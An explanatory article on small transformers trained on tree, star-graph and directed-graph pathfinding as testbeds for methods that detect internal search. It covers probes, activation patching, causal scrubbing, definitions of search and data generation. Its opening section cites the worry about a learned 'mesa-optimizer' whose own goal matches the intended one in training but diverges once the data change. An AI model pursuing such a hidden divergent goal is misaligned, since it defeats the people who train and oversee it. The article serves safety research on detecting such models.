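# Small transformers trained on graph search and pathfinding as tests for methods that detect search

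## What a graph-search testbed is and what it is for

A graph-search testbed is a small neural network used to test methods for detecting search inside networks. Researchers train it to find paths through a graph, then study how it does so. The network is usually a transformer, the design behind current language models, with only a few layers. Search here means computation that works through possible paths or reachable points, many steps ahead if needed, to choose a step that leads to a given goal, though some researchers want a narrower definition. A network could instead use a heuristic, a shortcut rule that often gives the right answer without working out which path reaches the goal. A detector is any method for deciding whether a trained network searches.

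A network that searches and one that relies on heuristics can score the same on every test their makers devise, yet behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, where the heuristics fail and the search still works. This is good if the search serves the goal the makers intended. In the project proposal *Understanding Search in Transformers*, Michael Ivanitskiy worried about a network that has learned to optimise for a goal of its own (a "mesa-optimizer"), which matches the intended goal on the test data but differs from it once the data change. Knowing that a network searches would give a safety researcher reason to look for the goal inside it. It might also help the researcher control the network, because some search procedures can be retargeted by replacing the goal and leaving the rest of the computation unchanged.

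A search detector is hard to check on a large language model because nobody knows the right answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability (the study of the computations inside a network), that people specify how such models learn but not what they learn. If a detector reports search in a large model, it may be right, or it may be reacting to something that merely accompanies search. Barez, Wu and colleagues also find that the field lacks standard protocols for evaluating its methods. Researchers often show that a method's output is understandable but pay less attention to whether it accurately describes the mechanism, which favours persuasive explanations over true ones.

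*Causal Scrubbing* (Redwood Research, 2022) presents a strict test for explanations of how a model works. Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers behind it, said in a later comment on the work that he thought nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy size. He advised researchers to judge techniques that use a model's internals by how well they do on some downstream task. A collection of small networks with known labels can provide such a task, because researchers can count how many networks a detector classifies correctly.

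Researchers must separately establish which algorithm a network has learned, because a known solution to the task does not reveal it. They can do this by reverse engineering the network or by constructing it to run a known algorithm, but the resulting ground-truth label must not come from the detector under test. The testbed also needs negative controls, networks known not to search, since otherwise a detector that always returns "search" would score perfectly.

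### From a chess model to mazes

The programme grew out of Ivanitskiy's work at Conjecture, an AI safety company, where he was part of a team that tried to find search in a fairly large transformer trained on human chess games. The attempt proved more ambitious than the team had expected, and he came away thinking it was unclear what "finding search" would even mean. In 2023 he proposed training a transformer on a toy task instead, meaning one with known solutions, so that a program could generate the training data and the whole setup would be easier to study. He chose mazes as the first such task and took the project to AI Safety Camp, which brings teams together around research projects. On his page about the project, he describes its aim as finding, understanding and re-targeting the search process inside transformers.

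Ivanitskiy was drawn to mazes because of the first move. Suppose two corridors leave the starting point and both look plausible. He argued in the proposal that a network that reliably takes the right one must in some sense have solved the entire maze before producing its first token. This is a good argument, but on a grid the target's coordinates already hint at a direction, and a network that simply heads that way will often choose correctly. Ivanitskiy's best outcome included a mechanistic account of the search, a transformer built by hand to perform it, and a way to read and set the states that a network targets, though he did not think this particularly likely. His team later found a representation of the maze inside its networks, but that falls short of finding a search. Other researchers have used graphs that are not laid out on a grid.

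### Graphs and the two-arm example

A graph consists of nodes (points) and edges (links between them). In a directed graph every edge runs one way, so the edge A→B allows a move from A to B but not back. A path is a chain of edges in which each begins where the previous one ended, and a node is reachable from another if a path leads from that other node to it. A tree is a graph with a single root and exactly one path from the root to each other node. A maze is also a graph, in which the cells are nodes and each opening between neighbouring cells is a two-way edge.

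One small tree will serve as the example throughout. The start S has two arms:

S → A → B → C

S → D → E → F

The correct first step from S is A if the goal is C, and D if the goal is F. A network that knows only which nodes are neighbours of S, and guesses between them, is right half the time. After the first step no choice remains, because A leads only to B and B only to C, so a network that can look up a single edge will finish the path correctly. Only the first step is difficult, because choosing it requires following the arms outward from A and D or working back from the goal.

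A transformer reads a sequence of tokens (the units of its vocabulary), so the graph has to become a list. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a network on trees in a format that many readers will find natural: first the edges, each as a pair of tokens, then the goal, then the root. In that format the two-arm graph might read

B→C, S→D, E→F, S→A, D→E, A→B, goal C, start S

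and the correct continuation is A, B, C. Brinkmann and colleagues shuffle the edges to keep the network from learning simple heuristics. It is easy to see what could go wrong without shuffling. If the list always ran down one arm and then down the other, the network could find the goal in the list, go back to the nearest edge that leaves S, and read off the answer without following anything. The names need shuffling as well, since a network that always saw C at the end of A's arm could memorise the pair.

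### Inside the transformer

Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of numbers. Every position in the sequence then keeps a running vector, the residual stream, to which each layer adds. As Brinkmann and colleagues describe it, a layer changes the vector $v$ at a position by two additions:

$$v_{\text{after}} = v_{\text{before}} + a + m$$

where $a$ is what the layer's attention heads write at that position and $m$ the output of its MLP, a small sub-network that transforms each position separately. Only the attention heads carry information from one position to another. At each position a head computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at others, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and writes the correspondingly weighted mixture of values into the stream. In the networks at issue here a position can draw only on itself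 and on earlier positions.

This kind of copying is enough to follow an edge. In the pair A→B, one head could copy A to the position of B, which then holds the complete edge. If the end of the sequence also holds B, a head in a later layer could use it to find the edge that ends in B and copy A from there. The second copy depends on the first, so the two heads can't be in the same layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many such steps the network can chain together.

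After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities. This completes one forward pass, which yields one token. To get the next token, the network runs again with the new one appended to its input. In the two-arm graph, the network must therefore choose between A and D in a single pass. It cannot first output B or E and read it back, as a language model can when it reasons in text.

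### Three tools

A **linear probe** is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read specific information from a network's activations, the vectors and other intermediate values it computes. Alain and Bengio (2016) named the tool in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, where the probe does not affect the network's training. For the two-arm task, a researcher might collect the final position's vector from thousands of graphs and fit a logistic regression that predicts whether B lies on the path to the goal.

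A probe can show that a linear classifier can read information from a network's activations, but not that the network uses that information. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls this gap between correlation and cause a main limitation of the method. It is a serious problem for detecting search, because the path could be present in the activations as a by-product while a heuristic picks the step. High accuracy also needs a baseline, since Belinkov reports that probes extract a good deal even from randomised networks. Belinkov describes a control by Hewitt and Liang, who train the same probe on random labels and subtract its score to discount what the probe has memorised. A linear probe that finds nothing is also inconclusive, because the information may be encoded non-linearly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes work in which a non-linear probe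 recovered the syntax of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes did.

**Activation patching.** Here the researcher intervenes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure, which carries over to the two-arm graph as follows. Run the network with goal C and save its activations. Run it again on the same edges with goal F, but overwrite one chosen activation with the saved one. Then see how far the output has moved from D towards A, which Brinkmann and colleagues measure as a difference in logits:

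$$LD(A, D) = \text{Logit}(A) - \text{Logit}(D)$$

If the difference changes from negative to positive, the patched activation was sufficient to bring back the answer for goal C. Patching in the opposite direction, from the run with the wrong goal into the run with the right one, tests whether the activation was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions can give different results. When either of two heads can do the same job, restoring one is enough to bring back the answer, but corrupting only one changes nothing.

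Patching can show that an activation causally affects the answer, but only with respect to the difference between the two prompts and only on prompts of that kind. In the example, the edges come before the goal in the sequence, so the activations at the edge positions are identical in both runs and patching them has no effect. The heads that assemble the edges would therefore look irrelevant, even though no search could run without them. A changed answer shows that the activation carries something that depends on the goal, but a goal-sensitive heuristic would need that too. Sometimes it shows even less. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites a finding by Makelov and colleagues that a patch to part of an activation can change behaviour by activating a dormant pathway, while the feature of interest normally travels by another.

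**Causal scrubbing.** The third tool tests a whole hypothesis about what the parts of a network do. The researcher states what each activation is supposed to represent, then swaps in activations from other inputs on which, according to the hypothesis, it represents the same thing. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) has a compact illustration: if a component supposedly detects whether the input is even, one can replace its activation with that from a different even input, and the output should not change. Activations that the hypothesis counts as irrelevant may come from any input at all. If the hypothesis is right, performance survives the scrambling. Brinkmann and colleagues express the surviving share as

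$$L_{CS} = \frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}}$$

where $L$ is the loss, a measure of prediction error: $L_{\text{model}}$ for the intact network, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ for the network after the swaps, and $L_{\text{random}}$ for a model that gives every token the same logit. A value of 1, or 100%, means that nothing was lost.

In a task like this one, the percentage makes weak hypotheses look better than they are. Suppose that the vocabulary held only the seven node names, that the intact network made no errors, and that the swaps removed all information about the goal, leaving the network evenly split between A and D. Its loss on the first step would be ln 2, about 0.69, against ln 7, about 1.95, for the random model, so the recovered share would be 64%. Averaged over all three steps of the path, the share would rise to 88%, because two of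 the steps involve no choice, even though the network would still be guessing at the one step that does. The baseline also varies between studies. Redwood Research defines 0% as the loss after a random shuffle of the labels, so its percentages and those of Brinkmann and colleagues are not directly comparable.

Even so, explanations can fall well short of the test. Redwood Research applied it to induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. A simple explanation of how they work recovered only 35% of a two-layer network's performance, while an amended one recovered 86%. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) acknowledges that the circuits it extracts do not fully meet the standard, even though the networks have sparse weights, which should make them easier to interpret.

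Causal scrubbing can reveal that a hypothesis leaves out something important, but passing does not guarantee that a hypothesis is true. Redwood Research notes that the method cannot distinguish two features that always coincide in the data. The two-arm graph contains such a pair, because for either goal, the node two edges before it is also the correct first step. A head that always steps back two edges from the goal would therefore pass the same tests as a head that identifies the right neighbour of S. Distinguishing these heads requires graphs with arms of other lengths.

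## Decide what counts as search before labelling a network

Suppose a researcher has worked out exactly what a network does with the two-arm graph when the goal is C. It looks up the edge that ends in C and gets B, looks up the edge that ends in B and gets A, and outputs A. Two people who agree on this description can still give the network different ground-truth labels, because one calls the process search and the other calls it following a chain. A detector that returns "search" would then be correct under only the first label.

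### Three definitions

In setting out the worry about mesa-optimizers, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function it represents explicitly. The definition depends on the algorithm inside the system, not on its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching.

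This suits a testbed, where two networks with the same scores may need different labels, but it leaves many questions unanswered. In the two-arm graph, the goal token C is part of the input. One could describe the network's objective as "1 if the path ends at C, otherwise 0", but the network may never compute that number. It's also unclear whether a copy of the token C counts as an explicitly represented objective. Hubinger and colleagues admit that nobody has a general and precise definition of "optimizer", which makes it hard to tell whether a given model is one. Hubinger called optimization "notoriously difficult to define" in a 2021 interview with the AI safety podcast AXRP.

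In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) looked for search in transformers and came to doubt that they knew what the word meant. Standard search algorithms generate candidate solutions, evaluate them and use the evaluations to refine the next round. People often search differently. Someone planning a long trip may start with a constraint, such as the need for a flight, without listing any complete itineraries. NicholasKees and janus therefore adopted a looser definition, in which a search narrows a large space of candidates to one solution that meets some criterion. Narrowing $2^N$ candidates to one takes $N$ bits of optimization, so choosing between two candidates takes one bit.

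The looser account covers search over constraints, which a detector would miss if it looked only for candidate solutions. But it may be too broad. NicholasKees and janus point out that an image classifier narrows a huge range of images down to a single class, which is not the kind of optimization that worries people. They use this example to criticize definitions based on convergence, but it seems to be a problem for their own account too.

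Other definitions are stricter. An early draft of the same post, *Searching for Search (old)*, requires search to instantiate candidate paths, evaluate them and select between them. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a study of a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, lists four components of a search algorithm: a representation of states, a model of which states each action leads to, a heuristic for deciding which state to expand, and a value function for choosing the final plan. By contrast, Rubi Hudson's *Searching for Searching for Search* (2024) gives a definition broad enough for every kind of search, but judges it useless because it gives no guidance on how to recognise search in a network.

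The graph studies mostly rely on an implicit functional definition, under which a network searches if it gives correct next steps on nearly any graph in its range and does so by computing which nodes are reachable. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on directed graphs without cycles and concluded that a network which masters the right training data can search almost any graph. They counted any next node on a path to the goal as correct, and also examined whether the networks used a correct algorithm or a heuristic. A lookup table could meet the first part of the definition but not the second, because it could give correct next steps without computing which nodes are reachable.

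### Four hard cases

| Case | Scores options on an explicit objective | Shrinks many candidates to one solution | Correct steps on nearly any graph, by computing reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing a tree from the goal | Doubtful | Yes | Yes, up to some depth |
| Computing every reachable set in parallel | Only in the final choice | Yes | Yes, up to some depth |
| Depth-first search written out as text | In the text as a whole, not in one forward pass | In the text as a whole | In the text as a whole |
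| Complete lookup table | No | Only if work done in training counts | Correct steps, but no reachability |

In a tree, a network that steps back from the goal (backward chaining) never has alternatives to score, because only one edge leads into C and only one into B. It has states and a way to move between them, but no use for the heuristic and the value function on the Sokoban study's list. It easily counts as search on the looser account, because every path to C goes through B and every path to B goes through A, so the network is narrowing down the first step by working through constraints.

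Saparov and colleagues report that their networks store, for each node, a set of nodes reachable from it, and enlarge these sets in parallel from layer to layer. On the two-arm graph, A's set would grow to {A, B, C} and D's to {D, E, F}, whether the goal was C or F. The network uses the goal only at the end, to pick the neighbour of S whose set contains it, and rejects neither arm before then.

If that last comparison counts as a search over two options with a yes-or-no score, then almost everything counts as search. Hudson notes that even a thermostat can be said to search over "up" and "down". NicholasKees and janus accept that much of a search may run without reference to the target, but they expect a significant part of a general-purpose algorithm to depend on the target. Someone who treats that expectation as a requirement could decline to label a network as searching even if it solves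 every graph in the test set.

**Depth-first search written out as text.** Depth-first search follows one branch until it gets stuck, then backs up and tries another. On the two-arm graph with goal C, a network that writes down every move might produce S, D, E, F, E, D, S, A, B, C. This text counts as search under all three definitions because it contains a wrong turn, a dead end and a recovery. Each forward pass does much less, since it only chooses the next move. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) constructs a two-layer transformer in which one attention head gives a higher score to children of the current node that do not yet appear in the text, and another gives a lower score to the node from which the search arrived. The network therefore moves to an unvisited child if there is one and otherwise backs up. The goal doesn't affect the choice of next move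 and only determines when to stop.

This network counts as searching if the label applies to the whole text, but not if it applies to one forward pass. A detector that reads the activations of a single pass should therefore return "no search", and a researcher who had labelled the whole text would wrongly count that as a miss.

**A complete lookup table**, meaning a model that learns the correct output for every input separately, is never a mesa-optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition. Training has already selected its outputs. Such a table still answers every question correctly, so a model can get a perfect score on a very small testbed from memory. With seven node names, there are 2,520 different two-arm graphs, each with two possible goals. A table with 5,040 rows would answer every first-step question about this shape, provided that it ignored the order of the edge list.

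Larger graphs make complete memorisation implausible. *Finding backward chaining circuits in transformers*, a later post by the team behind the tree study that Brinkmann led, estimates that there are about 5.6 × 10¹⁹ labelled binary trees of the size used in the study. The network trained on 150,000 of them and solved 99.7% of the unseen trees in the test set. This rules out a complete lookup table, but many different algorithms could still explain the result.

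### Is finding a path in a tree search?

Ma and Sojoudi write that in trees "the need for genuine search is largely absent", because at most one path connects any two nodes. By genuine search they mean choosing among alternatives, remembering what has already been explored, and backtracking when a branch fails. Directed graphs require all three because they contain branches, cycles and dead ends.

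The work they cite for trees largely supports them. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, prove that a one-layer transformer with a single attention head can learn to write the path from the goal to the root. They consider the path from the root to the goal harder, because a parent can have several children. To produce it, the network first writes the path backwards and then reverses it, using a second head to keep track of the stage. On the two-arm graph it would write B, A, S, A, B, C. It never visits a wrong node, so it never needs to backtrack.

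Brinkmann and colleagues, by contrast, call the task nontrivial because the network has to work out, within one forward pass, which of the available nodes the goal can be reached from. In a later post, they call it graph search, on the same grounds that Ivanitskiy gave for mazes. They concede that trees are simpler than directed graphs. They had first trained networks that solved directed graphs, but had trouble interpreting those networks by hand.

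The shape of the graph doesn't determine whether a network has to search. In Brinkmann's task, the prompt gives the goal and every edge of the tree, so the network can start at the goal and follow the edges backwards. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses a tree, but hides the goal at one of the leaves and rewards the network only for reaching it. The network then has to explore, remember its failures and backtrack, even though only one path leads to the goal.

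One extra edge changes this. If we add a node X to the two-arm graph, with an edge X→B but no path from S to X, a network that steps back from C to B finds two predecessors, A and X. It has to discard X because X can't be reached from S.

Ma and Sojoudi are right that the plain tree task requires no choice between alternatives, so a network trained on it can't show whether a detector would recognise such a choice. But the answer depends on a chain of edges that the network has to follow before taking its first step. A detector meant to catch networks that plan several steps ahead should flag this one, so it would be odd to group it with a lookup table as a negative control.

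### Four grades instead of yes or no

Hudson describes search and heuristics as the ends of a continuum, partly because a network with a fixed number of layers can only approximate a search that might run for any length of time. A graded label fits this better than a yes or no, and four grades are enough for the networks discussed so far.

| Grade | What the network does | First step from S when the goal is C |
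|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | Recalls what was correct for this input in training | Outputs A because it has met this graph with this goal |
| Local heuristic | Applies a shortcut rule, usually to nodes near the current one | Finds that A and D both lead onward, and guesses |
| Reachability up to a bounded depth | Follows edges from the start or the goal, up to a fixed number of steps | Finds C two edges beyond A, and outputs A |
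| General search | Tries alternatives and drops those that fail, until it finds the goal or has none left | Follows D as far as F, returns to S and takes A |

A local heuristic can look much better on some graphs than it does in the table. Brinkmann and colleagues found one in their network that favours children of the current node and disfavours leaves (nodes with no outgoing edges) other than the goal. On the two-arm graph, it can't choose between A and D. If D were the only node in the second arm, it would be a leaf, and the rule would correctly choose A for goal C without tracing any path to C. A researcher who tested the network only on graphs like this would see perfect accuracy and might well give it too high a grade.

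The label for bounded reachability should include the bound. Ma and Sojoudi provide an exact example with a variant of depth-first search that checks, before each move, whether the goal lies within $L-1$ edges of an unvisited child. They prove that a transformer with $k$ layers can do this for

$$L = 1 + 2^{k-3}, \qquad k \geq 3.$$

C is two edges from A, so the check needs $L = 3$, which takes four layers. With three layers, $L$ is only 2, so the check fails for both A and D, and the network uses a fixed order instead. Ma and Sojoudi add that this kind of check does not by itself select the shortest path.

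General search has no such built-in bound, so a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't do it in one forward pass. The grade therefore applies to a network together with the text it writes. In Ma and Sojoudi's ordinary depth-first search, each forward pass counts as a local heuristic and the whole text counts as general search, at least while there is room to write. A network that answers in a single pass still counts as bounded reachability, even if its bound exceeds the longest path in the test set.

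If a network must be labelled yes or no, bounded reachability and general search count as search in the broad sense used so far, while stored answers and local heuristics serve as negative controls. A detector built on Hubinger's definition might still correctly reject a network that only computes reachability. If researchers publish each network's grade, they can score that detector against the definition it was built for. The grade does not measure danger. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

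### Labels for each input

One network can need different labels on different inputs. Brinkmann's six-layer network steps back from the goal for up to five edges. Beyond that distance, it also steps back from other nodes and joins the pieces, and if that fails, it uses the heuristic about leaves. If the whole network were labelled "search", a detector that correctly returned "heuristic" on one of these last inputs would be marked wrong.

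The order of the edge list can also matter. The team analysed its network only on lists where deeper edges in the tree came first, and reports that the network does something slightly different when the order is reversed. A label based on that analysis applies only to lists with deeper edges first, even though the network was trained on shuffled edges.

Saparov and colleagues reconstructed their networks' computation separately for each of 2,000 graphs, 100 for each distance that the network had to look ahead. They counted an input as explained by the merging of reachable sets only if an unbroken series of merges carried information from every node on the correct path to the final output. They found the algorithm on almost all inputs to the trained networks, but not in an untrained network. This shows that the merges took place, but not that they alone produced the answer. Saparov and colleagues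 allow that other algorithms or heuristics may operate alongside the merges on some inputs, so one input can need two labels.

The grade can also change within a single answer, because only the first step from S requires the network to look ahead. A detector that returns "no search" at the next token may be correct, even if the network searched one token earlier.

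## Choose a graph task that shortcuts cannot solve

In the two-arm graph, a network has to look ahead only once, when it chooses between A and D. A graph task is useful for testing detectors if it contains many such choices and no simpler rule than looking ahead gets them right. Both conditions depend on the type of graph and how the researcher generates it.

### How far a network has to look

Saparov and colleagues measure the difficulty of a question by its lookahead. Let $P$ be the path from the start to the goal, and let $S_1, S_2, \dots$ be the paths that leave the start and share no other node with $P$. The lookahead is

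$$L = \min\{|P|, \max_i |S_i|\}$$

The lengths count edges, as the example in their paper shows. Its graph has the edges 4→1, 8→3, 3→6, 8→4 and 2→3, with start 8 and goal 6. The correct path 8→3→6 and the rival path 8→4→1 each have two edges and three nodes, and the paper gives the lookahead as 2. In the two-arm graph, both arms have three edges, so $L = 3$ whether the goal is C or F.

The formula takes a minimum because a network can identify the correct arm either by following it to the goal or by following all the other arms until they end. If D had no outgoing edge, the two-arm graph with goal C would have a lookahead of min{3, 1} = 1, because ruling out D would leave only A.

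A long path can therefore have a small lookahead. The trees that Brinkmann and colleagues use have 16 nodes, so the lookahead is never above 7. A path of 12 edges uses 13 of those nodes, and the remaining three can form a side branch of at most three edges, so the lookahead at the root is at most 3. Side branches are few and short when the path is long, which helps to explain why their network's rule about leaves works particularly well on long paths.

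Lookahead counts steps from the start, but a network can also work backward from the goal. In the example with goal 6, it could look up the edge that ends in 6, find 3, and finish in one step. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) leave out star graphs with two-edge arms in *The Depth Ceiling* for this reason, saying that they require no lookahead. A question with $L = 2$ may need only one lookup, so a testbed should rely mainly on questions with $L$ of 3 or more.

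### Five families of task

| Task | What the graph contains | Usual output | Shortcut to guard against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path in a tree | One path to the goal, side branches that end elsewhere | Whole path | Rule out children that are leaves |
| Path in a directed graph without cycles | Several paths, dead ends, nodes with several predecessors | First step | Count the edges at each node, or look only one or two steps ahead |
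| Path in a star graph | Equal arms | Whole path or first step | Read the answer from the order of the edges |
| Undirected connectivity | Separate clusters of linked nodes | Yes or no for every pair of nodes | Judge by the number of edges at each node |
| Path in a grid maze | Corridors and forks with coordinates | Whole path | Head towards the target |

Trees are convenient because the correct answer is unique, so it doesn't matter which algorithm the researcher used to find it. Brinkmann and colleagues always place the goal at a leaf and ask for the whole path, which makes the scoring rule important. Suppose a network guesses between A and D in the two-arm graph and looks up the rest. It gets 83% of the tokens right on average when it is given the correct earlier steps, as in training, but only half of the paths right when it has to write them alone. Brinkmann and colleagues use the second,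 stricter test, and every node must be correct.

**Star graphs** remove the cue that makes many trees easy. A star graph has at least two arms of equal length leaving the start, with the goal at the end of one of them. All the neighbours of the start look alike, so a network can't choose between them by counting edges or spotting a dead end. The two-arm graph is the smallest star with three-edge arms. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduced star graphs as a minimal task that needs lookahead, but points out that the task can be solved simply by tracing the only path back from the goal and then reversing it.

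They ask for the whole path, but each node after the first step can be found with a single lookup. In their experiments, networks trained on next-token prediction fail at that first step. Xu and colleagues ask only for the first node. They argue that any score above random guessing on their stars reflects planning over several steps. This seems right when the edges are shuffled and the arms have three or more edges, but the score doesn't show what kind of planning the network does. They train each network on a single arm length so that it can't learn easier questions first. On three-edge stars, a network can then succeed by always stepping back two edges from the goal. No node in a star has two predecessors, so a network that steps back from the goal never has to choose between nodes.

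**Directed graphs without cycles** do contain such choices, as the extra edge X→B showed. They can also contain several correct paths. Saparov and colleagues ask the model only for the next node. In training, they take the answer from one correct path drawn at random, but in testing they accept a step along any correct path.

**Undirected connectivity** tests whether a network computes reachability. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) give the network a table of which nodes are neighbours, and the network fills in the connectivity matrix, which shows for every pair of nodes whether any path links them. A graph with 20 nodes requires 190 yes-or-no answers. The task has no start, goal or next step, so it is a poor test for a detector that looks for a goal, and it can't show whether someone could swap that goal for another.

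Coordinates are a problem again in **grid mazes**, since a network may do well by heading towards the target. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) use mazes without cycles (trees drawn on a grid) and ask for the whole path. One remedy is a separate test set of mazes in which the correct first step always leads away from the target. These mazes should not be the training set, because the network could then learn to head away from the target instead.

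The difficulty of the first move depends on how the maze is made. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024) studies networks trained on 50,000 small mazes in which the start always lies at a dead end. Such a start has only one neighbour, so the first move is forced and is not evidence of planning. *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023) includes "forkless" mazes, in which no cell has more than two connections. These mazes offer a choice only if the start lies partway along the corridor, which makes them two-arm graphs whose arms may differ in length.

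Directed graphs seem the best choice for a general test of detectors, because they combine the difficulties of trees and stars and add competing predecessors. Networks trained on them are also harder to reverse-engineer, which is why Brinkmann's team switched to trees. A researcher who wants a network with a well-understood algorithm can reasonably use trees too, provided that the test trees with long paths also have long side branches.

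### Why random graphs are too easy

Saparov and colleagues generated directed graphs in three ways. The first, which they call naive, puts the nodes in a line. Each node then receives edges from randomly chosen earlier nodes, with a 5/8 probability of one edge and a 1/8 probability each of two, three or four. Every edge points forward along the line, so the graph has no cycles. The program then shuffles the node names and picks a start and a goal at random, trying again if no path connects them.

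Most of these questions have a lookahead of only 1 or 2. In a sample of 10 million graphs with 41 nodes, larger values became exponentially rarer, and Saparov and colleagues call values above 6 "astronomically unlikely". Large values are rare partly because paths in these graphs tend to be short. A predecessor chosen at random lies, on average, about halfway back to the front of the line, so a few steps back from any node usually reach it. Extra predecessors create even shorter routes. A large lookahead also needs a second long path from the start that avoids the first, and a random graph seldom has both.

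The **star distribution** contains stars whose arms vary in number and length. It includes questions with a large lookahead, but the start is always the only node without a predecessor, and every other node has exactly one.

The **balanced distribution** keeps the long arms and removes these regularities. The program first chooses a lookahead $L$, with every value equally likely in the training data. For $L = 3$, it could build the two-arm graph as follows:

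1. It lays down a chain of three edges from the start to the goal, S → A → B → C.
2. It adds one or more rival arms from S, each with three or four edges. Since no rival arm ends before the goal comes into view, there is no advantage in eliminating dead ends.
3. It may add a chain that leads into S, so that S is no longer recognisable as the node without a predecessor.
4. It may add further nodes, each with up to three parents and three children. It favours nodes that already have many edges, so a few nodes collect a lot of them. The X in the edge X→B is a node of this kind.
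5. It shuffles all the names.

After the fourth step, a network can no longer rely on each node having a single predecessor, or on all nodes having few edges. But the printed recipe does not seem to rule out a new node with S as its parent and C as its child, which would create a two-step route to the goal and reduce the lookahead. Anyone who reuses the recipe should recompute $L$ for the finished graph.

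### What each kind of training produced

Saparov and colleagues trained one network on each distribution, and a fourth on balanced graphs with lookaheads only up to 12. The networks have six layers, one attention head per layer and a hidden size of 16. Unlike most language models, they let every position attend to all the others, including later ones. The graphs had at most 41 nodes, which allows lookaheads up to 20, and training used 883 million examples. The table shows some of the networks' accuracies on new graphs, in per cent.

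| Trained on | Naive | Star | Balanced, $L=4$ | $L=5$ | $L=12$ | $L=14$ | $L=16$ | $L=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 99 | 81 | 93 | 26 | 40 | 51 | 50 | 49 |
| Star | 65 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 96 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Balanced | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| Balanced, $L \le 12$ | 99 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 67 | 49 |

The network trained on naive graphs gets 99% of new naive graphs right, but its accuracy falls from 93% at lookahead 4 to 26% at lookahead 5. A researcher who saw only the 99% figure could easily conclude that the network can search any graph of this size, when bounded reachability with a bound of about four would be a closer description.

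Its apparent recovery at larger lookaheads comes from guessing. With 41 nodes, a graph can have up to eight arms of five edges, so a guess between the arms is often wrong. Three arms of 14 edges would need 43 nodes, so from lookahead 14 onwards only two arms fit and a guess is right about half the time. Accuracies at different lookaheads are therefore not comparable unless they are adjusted for the number of arms. Xu and colleagues make this adjustment for their star graphs by rescaling accuracy so that 0 means random guessing and 1 means a perfect score.

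The network trained on stars, by contrast, scores at least 92% on the balanced graphs at every lookahead up to 20, but only 65% on the naive graphs, where most questions need just one or two steps. Lookahead therefore can't be the only thing that makes a graph difficult. A likely reason for the low score is that more than a third of the nodes in a naive graph have two or more predecessors, while no node in a star has more than one. The balanced graphs also contain such nodes, but fewer of them when the arms take up most of the space.

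Training on the full balanced distribution gives at least 96% accuracy on every test. The network trained only on lookaheads up to 12 gets 99% right at lookahead 13, 96% at 14, 84% at 15 and 67% at 16, then about 50% from 17 onwards. Saparov and colleagues conclude that it generalises only to 13 and 14, but its accuracy at 15 and 16 is still well above guessing. If this network is used as a test case, the questions at 15 and 16 need their own labels or should be left out.

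These results come from one network per distribution, and Saparov and colleagues report large differences between training runs in their other experiments. The gap between 99% and 26% is much too large to be explained by such variation, but a difference of two or three points is weak evidence.

### Generating the data

**Edge order.** An edge list that keeps each arm together and in order reveals the first step, as the two-arm example showed. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) used an "arm-wise" shuffle, which rearranges whole arms but not the edges within them. Frydenlund (2025) points out in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* that this shuffle lets a network find the answer by looking back a fixed distance from the goal.

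A network that reads from left to right can pass information only forwards, so it needs one rule for when A→B comes before B→C and another for when it comes after. To check how much of the difficulty comes from this constraint, Frydenlund uses an arm-wise shuffle, which interleaves the arms but keeps the edges of each arm in order. The interleaved list may still contain a small clue. If all interleavings of the two arms are equally likely, the arm that starts last also finishes last in 60% of cases, so a network that relies on this pattern will choose correctly that often. A full shuffle of the edges is safer for a testbed, and Frydenlund uses one in his remaining experiments.

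A network trained on a fixed set of examples can learn accidental patterns or memorise answers. Saparov and colleagues instead generate new graphs throughout training. They set aside the first few batches as the test set and remove any later example that exactly matches a test example. Frydenlund also generates new samples during training, after finding that the original star-graph experiments led to overfitting.

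A newly generated sample may repeat an earlier question. Frydenlund uses only as many node names as the graph has nodes, and his smallest star graph has nine. This allows 362,880 combinations of graph and goal, ignoring edge order, so each would appear about 275 times in 100 million training samples. An exact-match filter on the input would miss a repeated graph whose edges are in a different order. For small graphs, it is better to sort the edges before comparing. This hardly matters for larger graphs, because repeats are rare.

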